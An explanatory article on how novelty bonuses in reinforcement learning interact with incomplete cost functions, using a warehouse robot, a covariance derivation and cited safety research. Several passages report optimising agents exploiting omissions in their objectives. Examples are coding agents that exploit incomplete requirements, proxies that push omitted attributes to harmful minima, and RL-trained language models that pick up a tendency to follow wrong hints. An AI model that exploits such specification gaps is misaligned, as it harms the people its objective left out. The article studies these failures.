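# Novelty-Seeking Exploration and Incomplete Cost Functions

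## Rewards, costs and novelty bonuses

Novelty-seeking exploration is a family of techniques in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for what it achieves, and training shifts it towards behaviour that has earned more reward. Novelty-seeking methods add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which keeps the agent exploring when it cannot yet reach the ordinary reward. Agents that work near people or expensive equipment often also have a cost function, a separate rule that penalises harm. The people who write this rule or fit it to data can easily leave something out. Designers of any agent that has both a novelty bonus and a cost function need to consider whether the bonus makes such omissions more dangerous.

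### States, policies and the cost budget

For a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse, the *state* is everything about its current situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, speed and load, and where nearby people are. Its *actions* include turning, braking and setting down a parcel. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the robot receives a reward r, say 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. The robot need not know these probabilities beforehand. Together, these elements form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

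The aim of training is a policy that does well over the long run. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the standard measure, the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a delivery a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as one now.

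Nothing in J(π) limits the damage that the robot does on its way to the next parcel. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but would then have to decide how many parcels a collision is worth. Achiam and colleagues argue that it can be more convenient to state the constraints separately. Their case is a factory arm that learns to assemble a new product and could, while experimenting, damage the plant or injure someone working nearby. The framework they use is the constrained Markov decision process, which they take from Altman's work of 1999. It adds a specified cost c, the penalty that the cost function assigns to a state and action, and a cost budget d. The problem becomes:

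maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

A policy that keeps to the budget is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. Designers can use several cost functions, each with its own budget. This formulation is still the usual one. For example, *CSPO* (2026), which presents a newer algorithm for safe reinforcement learning, uses the same definition.

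When the dynamics are known, linear programming solves small problems of this kind exactly. For neural network policies, Achiam and colleagues change the policy in small steps, using data the current policy has just collected to estimate whether the next one will stay within d. Another approach includes the constraint in the reward. The agent maximises r − λc, where the multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost reduces the reward, and the algorithm adjusts λ during training until the constraint holds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train simulated robots this way, using a learned estimate of the risk of ending up in an unsafe state in place of c.

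The budget applies to the average cost. Suppose the warehouse robot is allowed an average cost of 5 per shift (leaving discounting aside). A policy that incurs no cost on ninety-nine shifts and 500 on the hundredth meets the limit exactly. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) notes that the standard algorithms all constrain an expectation, and distinguishes them from stricter versions that cap the probability of an overrun, apply the limit in every state, or require the agent to meet it with probability one. Zhang and Guo get a strict version simply by making the cost either 0 or 1 and setting the budget to 0. Since costs are never negative, an average of zero rules out even rare violations. All of these methods enforce c more strictly, but they don't add anything its designers left out.

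*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview in *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes three routes to safety: constraints, penalties inside the reward, and shields. A shield blocks actions that its specification marks as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two variants: one gives the agent a list of permitted actions, and the other replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a written safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. It gives no protection against a state that the model wrongly marks as harmless.

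### Why researchers added a bonus

A robot that is rewarded for deliveries but begins with random movements may go a very long time without delivering anything, and until it does, every policy looks equally good. Researchers call rewards that come this rarely sparse. As Houthooft, Chen and colleagues explain in *VIME* (2016), an agent that has not yet obtained any reward has no feedback on how to improve.

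The older remedy is to have the agent occasionally take a random action instead of the one it rates best. This works when rewards are close by. If a reward lies behind one particular sequence of twenty left-or-right choices, choosing at random finds it about once in a million attempts. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the usual test case. The player must collect keys and avoid deadly obstacles, and rewards are hundreds of steps apart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) mention in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random player picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

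So researchers changed what the agent maximises. In place of r it receives

r + βn

where n is the novelty bonus, a number that is high in states that are rare or hard to predict given the agent's own experience, and β is a weight that the designers choose. With β at zero the agent is an ordinary one. With a large β it explores almost for its own sake. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow the weight to shrink as training goes on, and they point out that the sum also has a reading as a constrained problem: maximise the reward subject to collecting at least a certain amount of bonus. An agent with both additions therefore works under a ceiling on specified cost and, in effect, above a floor on exploration.

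### Three measures of novelty

**Counting visits.** The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has been in state s:

n = 1/√N(s)

The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Caron and colleagues trace the version that counts pairs of state and action, β/√N(s,a), to Strehl and Littman in 2008. There the bonus serves a statistical purpose, because an estimate from few trials may be badly wrong. The algorithm therefore treats little-tried options as better than they have looked so far, and this optimism yields formal guarantees on how fast it learns.

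Counting stops being useful when there are too many states. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of a simulated walking robot whose states and actions together have 26 dimensions. If each dimension is divided into only ten bins, the table of counts needs 10²⁶ entries, nearly all of which stay empty. A camera image has far more dimensions. One solution is to use pseudo-counts, which are calculated from a statistical model of past observations. A state the agent has never visited can then have a positive count because it resembles states the agent has visited.

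**Prediction error.** Another option is to train a model to predict something about each state and to pay the agent for the model's mistakes, since networks tend to err less on inputs that resemble their training data. The obvious thing to predict is the next state. If f(s,a) is the model's forecast and s′ is what follows, the bonus is the distance between them:

n = ‖f(s,a) − s′‖

Burda and colleagues chose an odder target. Their method, random network distillation, goes as follows.

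1. Before training starts, the designers create two neural networks. The *target* has random weights, which never change. The *predictor* has weights that training can adjust.
2. When the agent makes an observation x, such as a frame of the game, each network turns it into a list of numbers: f(x) from the target, g(x) from the predictor.
3. The agent's bonus is the squared difference between the two lists, n = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².
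4. The algorithm then adjusts the predictor, on the observations the agent has gathered, to make that difference smaller.

The target's output has no meaning. It just has to be a fixed function of the observation, so that the predictor can learn to match it only where there is training data. Burda and colleagues first tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of those examples rose.

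In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the bonus had a mean score of 8,152, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it and 4,753 for the average human player. An agent that received only the bonus, and no game score, found more than half of the rooms on the first level. In a design choice relevant to safety, Burda and colleagues let the stream of bonuses continue past "game over". They reasoned that ending it there could make the agent too risk-averse to attempt a difficult manoeuvre that might lead somewhere new. That is sensible in a simulator, where failure only means a restart.

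*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) keeps the method's pair of networks but samples the target's outputs from a normal distribution, which is meant to make the bonus more consistent.

**Information gain.** The third measure pays the agent for what it learns. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the parameters θ of its model of the environment: its beliefs about how the environment works. Each transition from one state to the next updates those beliefs, and the bonus is the size of the update:

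n = KL[p(θ after the transition) ‖ p(θ before it)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are identical. Suppose the warehouse robot assigns a 50 per cent probability to the floor of a certain room being slippery. If one drive across it raises that probability to 90 per cent, the bonus is about 0.37. If a later drive raises it from 90 to 91 per cent, the bonus is about 0.0006.

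Houthooft and colleagues built the first practical version for neural networks. Exact updating is infeasible with thousands of weights, so they gave each weight a bell curve instead of a single value and measured how far the curves shifted. The measure is attractive in theory, but a 2022 survey, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, concluded that it was still hard to estimate efficiently in difficult tasks. A substitute that needs less computation trains several models side by side and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. Caron and colleagues show that for such an ensemble the disagreement is equivalent to the *expected* information gain, so the agent can compute it before acting.

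Most of these bonuses fade as the agent gains experience. The count bonus does so by construction, at the rate 1/√N. Caron and colleagues prove that information gain also falls to zero under mild conditions (roughly, the agent's initial beliefs must not rule out the truth), though the rate they derive is slower in higher dimensions. The random network distillation bonus fades too in ordinary use, because its target is a fixed function that the predictor can learn, although imperfect training can leave some error. The error in predicting the next state need not fade when outcomes are random, because more data does not make them predictable. The agent can then keep collecting the bonus from pure noise.

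### The warehouse

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) observes that exploring means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. It adds that common methods, which either act at random or view untried actions optimistically, don't try to avoid danger. This looks harmless in an Atari game, where the agent only loses some score. To illustrate what can happen outside games, the paper uses a fictional office cleaning robot, which is similar to the parcel robot.

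The robot's designers have written a cost function that assigns a cost of 1 to each collision and 1 to each second the robot spends in marked floor zones around the loading machinery. The budget is an average cost of 5 per shift. The cost function has no entry for the battery store, where spare cells lie beneath thin floor panels. The robot's weight cracks the cells without any impact that would register as a collision, so the specified cost of driving there is zero even though it does real harm. The difference between the specified cost and the real harm is the *cost gap*. So far the robot has worked only in the main aisles, one of which has a broken display that flickers at random.

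| Place | Specified cost | Actual harm | Familiar to the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisles | 0, barring collisions | None, barring collisions | Yes |
| Marked zones | 1 per second | Risk to people and machinery | Hardly |
| Empty rooms | 0 | None | No |
| Battery store | 0 | Cracked cells | No |
| Aisle with the flickering display | 0 | None | Yes, but not the next flicker |

The robot maximises r + βn, deliveries plus novelty, while keeping its expected specified cost within the budget. The claim examined here is that the novelty bonus draws such an agent towards the states its cost function covers worst. The robot would then drive into the battery store more often than it would for deliveries alone. The bonus would also draw it to the edges of the marked zones, which form the constraint boundary, the line between what the specified cost permits and what it penalises or forbids.

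## What an incomplete cost function is

The cracked cells in the battery store are real harm for which the warehouse robot pays nothing. To measure omissions like this one, let h(s,a) be the true cost of taking action a in state s, meaning the harm the designers would want counted. Let c(s,a) be the specified cost, in the same units. The cost gap is

g(s,a) = max(0, h(s,a) − c(s,a))

and a *blind spot* is a region of states and actions where g is large. How large is a matter of judgement. A warehouse manager who can live with a few scuffed shelves may still care a great deal about anything that could start a fire.

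Here, h stands for the judgement designers would reach if they saw an outcome and understood its consequences. Nobody has written h down, since designers who had it would use it as the cost function. Researchers can therefore measure a cost gap only in hindsight, or in a test environment where they keep a second cost function hidden from the agent.

Some invented figures for the warehouse show how the definition works:

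| Event | True cost | Specified cost | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a shelf | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crossing the battery store | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One second just outside a marked zone, within reach of a machine | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One second in a marked zone that no longer contains a machine | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the cost function penalizes the robot for something harmless. The warehouse may make fewer deliveries as a result, but nobody is injured. The maximum in the formula keeps this excess penalty from counting as a negative gap, which could otherwise cancel out a missing penalty elsewhere in the building.

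### Where gaps come from

A designer can miss a hazard altogether, as with the battery store. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it. But the robot could also short-circuit sockets or damage walls, and listing every such disruption may not be feasible. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects cases from real products. One robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that came to light only after the machines went into use in Asia. The paper gives three reasons why designers don't know about side effects beforehand: they are hard to identify in advance, machines end up in settings unlike the ones used for testing,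 and people differ in what they mind.

A designer can also know about a hazard but draw its boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the floor markings end one metre from a loading machine whose arm reaches a metre and a half. The half-metre strip just outside the markings is as dangerous as the marked zone, but the cost function assigns no penalty for driving there. Reviewers can easily overlook this kind of gap because the cost function has an entry for the machine.

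Other harms depend on facts that the robot's sensors miss. Suppose one parcel in ten contains glass and the robot can't tell which. Setting a parcel down hard does 10 units of damage to a glass parcel and none to the others. The robot observes the same state in both cases, so its cost function must assign the same cost to both. If it assigns the average, 1 unit, it understates the damage to each glass parcel by 9 units.

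A related problem arises when harm builds up over time. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) points out that constrained planning normally assumes a known cost for each state and action, whereas real harm may depend on the whole course of events. If the panels in the battery store held for two crossings and broke on the third, no fixed cost per crossing would be right. The paper's method trains a recurrent neural network to predict how severe the harm is from complete, labelled runs, and limits the share of runs that may fall into each harmful category. The cost can then depend on the whole run, but the method still requires examples of the harm. In the paper's experiments, these came from an agent trained without regard for side effects.

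Finally, a cost function learned from labels can have a gap wherever labels are missing. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose learning the objective from a user's feedback, hoping to capture intentions too fuzzy to write down. They acknowledge that machine learning performs poorly outside its training distribution. Suppose the warehouse replaces its rules with a network trained on 10,000 seconds of labelled video, all from the main aisles and the marked zones. That video does not determine what the network will output for the battery store.

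### Why designers can't simply finish the list

Economists recognize a similar problem in contracts, which cannot specify what each party must do in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares these contracts to reward functions and concludes that misspecified rewards are a basic feature of the problem, which better engineering alone won't remove. Human workers fill the gaps in their contracts with a general sense of what their community considers wrong, which the warehouse robot lacks because it has only the entries in its cost function.

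Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to quantify how much designers would have to specify. They consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed reward function defined on outcomes. To keep the agent's expected performance above a chosen safety threshold, the function must carry at least a certain amount of information about the designers' real preferences, given by the product of two factors. One grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a single safe outcome. The other is 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome. When p is tiny, the agent will be unable to bring about most of the safe outcomes the designers list, so the list has to be very long. For a coding agent, Marklund et al. suggest terabytes of information per outcome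 and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

These magnitudes are guesses, and the basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. That is too pessimistic for most hazards, because anyone who knows that cracking one battery cell is bad can infer that cracking another is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the number of clusters needed could still be huge. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to expect a complete specification in a complex environment, but it doesn't establish how many entries a warehouse robot needs.

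### Zero by default

A hand-written cost function usually starts from zero and adds a penalty for each listed event that occurs, so an unlisted event adds nothing. A cost of zero can therefore mean either that the designers considered an action and found it harmless or that they never thought of it, and an optimiser cannot tell which. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference about the rest, and that an agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage.

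For the warehouse robot, the tiny advantage might be a route through the battery store that is two seconds shorter than the aisle. If both routes have a specified cost of zero, an agent that maximises discounted deliveries will prefer the store, because the cost function omits any penalty for entering it.

An incomplete cost function matters more the better the agent searches. A robot that moved at random would seldom find the shortcut, and in Marklund and colleagues' model, random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that write software. Requirements were incomplete long before these agents existed, but the agents search systematically and make attempts orders of magnitude faster than people do, so even without any intention to deceive, they exploit omissions that a human programmer might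 never run into.

A learned cost function has no fixed default, so its output in an unfamiliar place depends on what it happened to learn in training. If the network in the warehouse has learned to associate harm with yellow floor paint, it may return a cost near zero for the plain grey floor of the battery store, or a high cost if there is a yellow sticker on the door. Although the error can go either way, serious harm is rare, so most labels in a typical data set will be zero. I expect this to pull many of the estimates downwards.

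There is some evidence that such errors tend to make the predicted cost too low. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains teams of agents mostly inside a learned simulator, which predicts both what will happen and what it will cost. Over 14-step windows, the predicted cost was lower than the real cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third on the two tasks examined. Missing labels were apparently not the main cause, so a learned cost can be too low even where its labels are good. On one of those tasks, a simulated battle, the part of the model that assigns costs to given situations was off by less than 1 per cent of the real cost, and the forecasts of what would happen next seem to account for more of the error.

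### A penalty that multiplies zero

If an agent keeps causing harm, the obvious response is to raise the penalty. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a small example in which this achieves nothing. An agent makes a single choice between two actions, and the budget for true cost is zero. The harmful event never appeared in the training data, so the learned cost of both actions is zero. As before, the multiplier λ sets how heavily the cost weighs against the reward:

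| Action | Reward | True cost | Learned cost | Reward − λ × learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent picks the unsafe action. The algorithm then measures the real cost, which exceeds the budget by 1, and raises λ by a fixed step. But λ multiplies zero in both rows, so the values in the last column stay at 0 and 1, and the agent makes the same choice again. This repeats for ever, with λ growing without limit.

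In general, the agent prefers the unsafe action whenever

r(unsafe) − r(safe) > λ [c(unsafe) − c(safe)]

Increasing λ magnifies only the cost differences already in the learned function. If the learned cost of the unsafe action had been 0.01, any λ above 100 would have reversed the choice. But the learned costs are equal, so the right-hand side is zero for every λ.

The example is an easier case than the warehouse, because the algorithm measures the true cost and the designers can at least see from the runaway multiplier that something is wrong. In the warehouse, the cost function is the only measure of cost. It is zero in the battery store, so crossing the store does not raise λ, and the logs show no problem until somebody lifts a floor panel. A policy that crossed the store on every trip would satisfy even a cost budget of zero.

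### What optimisation does to an omitted attribute

An omission permits harm, but does optimisation actively produce it? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identify conditions under which it must. They describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about, each with a minimum value, and make the following assumptions:

1. The person's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises.
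2. Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
3. The robot's objective, the *proxy*, rises with each attribute it includes but includes fewer than L of them.
4. The robot keeps improving the proxy until it reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, the highest feasible value.

If the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, which would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. It could then raise the proxy by spending those resources on an included attribute, so it would not yet have settled.

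An omitted attribute's minimum need not be terrible, but the main theorem gives the condition under which it will be, provided the attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes. Under this condition, for any level of utility, a low enough minimum for an omitted attribute guarantees that optimisation eventually brings utility to that level or below.

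Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, utility rises at first, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the system can still increase the proxy, so it continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, so the early results would have been misleading evidence that the proxy was a good one.

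The model also applies to costs if one treats a harm as an attribute with the sign reversed, so that intact battery cells are something valuable that the robot's objective omits. The second assumption then becomes important, because it requires that neglecting the cells free something the robot can use for deliveries. It does if the battery store lies on a shortcut. If the store is at the far end of the building, cracking cells saves no time, and a robot whose objective includes only deliveries will leave them alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly concludes that, in general, whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions, and that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe.

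### Research on negative side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in utility. But it is hard to hold attributes constant when nobody has listed them, and much of the research on negative side effects, which are undesired effects beyond the intended ones, addresses this difficulty.

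One approach penalises change itself. Amodei and colleagues begin with the simplest version, which penalises the distance between the present state and the initial one. An agent with this penalty would resist all change, including changes made by people, so the warehouse robot would have a reason to stop staff from restocking shelves. A better baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designers represent the state, since a spinning fan can be represented as constant or as always changing.

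Another idea is to penalise the agent's potential influence. A standard measure of this is *empowerment*, the amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to its future states. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button which cuts the power to a million houses provides only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not. Penalising empowerment can even encourage damage, because an agent that breaks a vase now loses the option of breaking it later.

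Penalizing change could help with hazards that designers forgot, but only if the change shows up in the robot's state. If the sensors can't detect the cells beneath the floor, so the state contains no information about them, a crossing that cracks ten of them incurs no such penalty.

The remaining approaches rely on people's judgement, either by adding penalties after someone has reported a side effect or by treating the written reward only as evidence of what its designers wanted. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe their system, which learns about side effects from feedback and reduces them as far as it can without losing more than a set amount of performance on its main task. Because the task comes first, they consider the method unsuitable where side effects threaten safety. They also observe that a side effect that stops an agent from finishing its task is relatively easy to identify,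 while one that doesn't affect the task is usually hard to spot at the design stage. The battery store belongs to the harder group, since the parcels arrive on time.

### What incompleteness is not

A cost gap is different from randomness. If the robot slips on a wet floor in one case out of five and hits a shelf, the expected cost of driving there is 0.2. The cost function assigns a cost to every collision that occurs, so there is no gap, even though each slip is unpredictable. The flickering display in the main aisle is also random, but harmless. The damage in the battery store is a gap, even if anyone who knew about the panels could predict it perfectly.

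A gap is also different from the uncertainty a model outputs. A learned cost function might return 0.2 ± 0.5 for an unfamiliar empty room. That uncertainty is large, but the true cost and the gap are both zero. In the two-action example, the model could output a cost of zero for the unsafe action with no uncertainty, and the gap would still be 1.

The formula for g gives a gap even when a cost function is complete, if its weights are too low. Suppose the designers list every hazard but assign each one a tenth of its true cost. Crossing the battery store then costs 0.3 instead of 3, a gap of 2.7. The designers can correct for this across the whole function by lowering the limit, because limiting the specified cost to 0.5 per shift has exactly the same effect as limiting the true cost to 5. Lowering the limit can't correct for a hazard whose specified cost is zero.

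Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments show how much the weight can matter when the cost estimates are usable. In a simulated battle of eight units against eight, the cost was the number of the team's own units lost, with survivors also counted as lost if any enemies remained. With a weight of 0, the average cost was 5.28 and the team won 63 per cent of its battles. With a weight of 1, the average cost fell to 1.75 and the team won 97 per cent. With a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat, won no battles and incurred the full cost of 8.

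Wrong *relative* weights are harder to correct. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that leave attributes out, although a proxy can also include every attribute in simplified form. It then analyses proxies that include everything but make trade-offs differently from people. In its example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but with the wrong exchange rate between them, it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

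They prove that a proxy of this kind can drive true value down to a given level exactly when some efficient state, one where no attribute can rise without another falling, is already that bad. This shows that such proxies exist, but they note that it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. It also means that filling in every missing entry is not enough. For example, if each cracked cell adds 0.01 to the cost and each delivery earns 1, then with λ at 1 the robot will crack up to 99 cells to deliver one more parcel.

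A robot with a complete and well-weighted cost function may still have accidents while it is learning. It may hit a shelf because it has not yet learned its stopping distance, but the cost function penalizes the collision, so it brakes earlier next time. Amodei and colleagues call this a safe exploration problem and distinguish it from a wrong objective, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. If the cost function omits the battery store, for example, the robot will learn only that crossing it carries no penalty, however much experience it has.

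## Why novelty and missing costs tend to coincide

After a few months of deliveries, the warehouse robot has driven the main aisles thousands of times but has never entered the battery store. Its designers know the aisles well too, because they watched the robot work there while they wrote the cost function, but they forgot about the store. The store is both new to the robot and missing from the cost function because nobody had a reason to go there. The argument against novelty bonuses generalises from cases like this.

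1. A cost function is most accurate in situations that its authors thought about or that its training data covered.
2. A novelty bonus is highest in states that are rare in the agent's own experience.
3. Situations that are rare for the agent are often ones that the authors or the data missed too.
4. Where the cost function has no entry, no penalty offsets the bonus.

If all of this holds, adding the bonus raises the expected cost gap, the average amount of harm that the cost function leaves out. This happens even if the robot has no information about the omissions, as long as it prefers unfamiliar places and the omissions are there.

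### The condition in symbols

Let x be one outing by the robot, such as a trip down an aisle or a visit to an empty room. Without a bonus, the robot makes outing x with probability p₀(x). The outing has novelty n(x) and cost gap g(x). A simple model of the bonus multiplies the probability of each outing by a factor that grows with its novelty:

p_β(x) = p₀(x) exp(βn(x)) / Z(β)

Z(β) is the sum of the numerators over all outings, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula describes an idealised agent that likes novelty but incurs a penalty for departing from its old habits. It gives the distribution p that maximises the average of βn minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p₀.

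The expected gap is G(β) = Σ p_β(x) g(x). To find out how it responds to a slightly larger bonus, take the logarithm of p_β(x), which is log p₀(x) + βn(x) − log Z(β), and differentiate. The derivative of log Z(β) is E_β[n], the average novelty of the robot's current outings, so

dp_β(x)/dβ = p_β(x) (n(x) − E_β[n])

Outings of above-average novelty become more common and the rest become rarer. Multiplying by g(x) and adding up gives

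dG/dβ = E_β[ng] − E_β[n] E_β[g] = Cov_β(n, g)

This is the covariance of novelty and cost gap. A slightly larger bonus increases uncounted harm when the covariance is positive, meaning that more novel outings tend to have larger gaps, and reduces that harm when the covariance is negative.

Biologists have used a version of this standard identity for decades. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the form common in studies of natural selection, in which the average value of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and fitness. In the warehouse, novelty takes the place of fitness, and the cost gap is a trait that spreads because it is correlated with novelty.

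Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for language models that undergo reinforcement learning. They let s be a score for some property of an output, and ω the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one after a training step. The average score then changes by

Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

where Δs is any change in the score of the output itself. If β rises by a small amount δ, then ω is about 1 + δ(n − E[n]), and the covariance term becomes δ Cov(n, g), as above. The other term is zero as long as each outing keeps the same gap. It would be negative if somebody found the cracked cells and added the missing penalty.

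Soubki and colleagues call a property that spreads in this way a hitchhiker. They first demonstrated it with a small artificial policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on the quality of an action, and a separate property correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The property became more common during training where the correlation was positive and rarer where it was negative. They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from a user in each prompt and a reward that depended only on correct answers. The equation, estimated from samples, closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong hints over 100 updates. Neither experiment involved a novelty bonus or a safety cost. They do show that a developer could estimate the covariance during training, given a way to score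 the property of interest, though finding such a score is the hard part for a cost gap.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes.

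The derivative covers only a small increase in the bonus. For a bonus of any size, the total change is

G(β) − G(0) = Cov₀(exp(βn), g) / E₀[exp(βn)]

where the subscript 0 means that the averages use the robot's behaviour before the bonus. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to the software that surrounds language model agents, proves a result of this form for data weighted exponentially by how well each action turned out. Carried over to novelty, the result guarantees that the expected gap does not fall if, among outings of equal novelty, the average gap never decreases as novelty rises. This condition is weaker than it may sound. Many novel places can be harmless so long as the average over novel places is worse than the average over familiar ones.

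### The warehouse in numbers

Suppose that a visit to the battery store, with a few crossings of the floor panels, does 10 units of damage that the cost function misses. Take β = 2 and the following starting values:

| Place | Share of outings without bonus | Novelty | Cost gap | Share with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisles | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Empty rooms | 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
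| Battery store | 0.02 | 1 | 10 | 0.08 |

The bonus multiplies the weight of the aisles by exp(0.2), about 1.22, and the weight of each of the other two places by exp(2), about 7.39. The weights become 1.10, 0.59 and 0.15, and dividing them by their sum, 1.84, gives the last column. The expected gap per outing rises from 0.20 (0.02 × 10) to about 0.80.

Because the empty rooms and the store are equally novel, the robot visits the rooms four times as often as the store with or without the bonus, so most of the extra exploration is harmless. The expected gap quadruples because visits to the store quadruple, and this matters because the gap there is large. If a visit did only 0.1 units of damage, the expected gap would still quadruple, but the increase from 0.002 to 0.008 would be too small to matter in practice. The argument therefore requires only one serious omission among the unfamiliar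 places, even if most of them are safe.

If we add the broken display and give it 0.02 of the outings, the aisles' share falls to 0.88. Watching the display does no harm, but if the bonus is based on prediction error, its novelty might be 2, because the robot can't predict the flickers. With β at 2, the robot then spends 38 per cent of its outings in front of the display, which lowers the expected gap from 0.80 to about 0.51.

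| β | Expected gap without the display | Expected gap with the display |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0.16 |

With the display, the expected gap peaks just before β = 2. After that the covariance is negative, because the most novel outing available to the robot is harmless. At β = 4 the robot does less uncounted damage than it did with no bonus, but it spends 90 per cent of its outings watching a broken screen. The condition from *HarnessMDP* fails here because the average gap is 0 in the aisles, 2 across the equally novel rooms and store, and 0 at the display.

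The model leaves out several features of real agents. It treats outings as independent choices from a list, whereas a real robot must pass through one place to reach another. It also holds n fixed, although novelty wears off. And because it only rescales probabilities, an outing with a probability of zero stays at zero. Soubki and colleagues likewise note that, under their own policy, a property that no output displays can neither spread nor shrink. Designers use novelty bonuses largely to produce behaviour that agents would almost never have shown before, and the formula probably understates the effect for such behaviour.

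### What the agent has seen and what the cost function covers

"Unfamiliar" has a different meaning in each half of the argument. For the bonus, it means rare in the agent's experience. For the cost function, it means absent from what the authors considered or from the labelled data. The warehouse has places of every combination:

| | Little or no cost gap | Large cost gap |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the robot | Main aisles | Strip just outside a marked zone, if a busy route crosses it |
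| Unfamiliar to the robot | Empty rooms, marked zones | Battery store |

The covariance is positive when most of the uncounted harm lies in the bottom row. If it lies in the top row, the bonus can help. Suppose the battery store were safe, but the usual route down the aisles passed through the strip within reach of the loading machine, with an average gap of 0.5 per trip. The expected gap would fall from 0.45 without the bonus to 0.30 at β = 2, because the robot would spend less time on the dangerous route and more in empty rooms. Routine harm is common in practice, and a novelty bonus gives an agent no special reason to seek it out.

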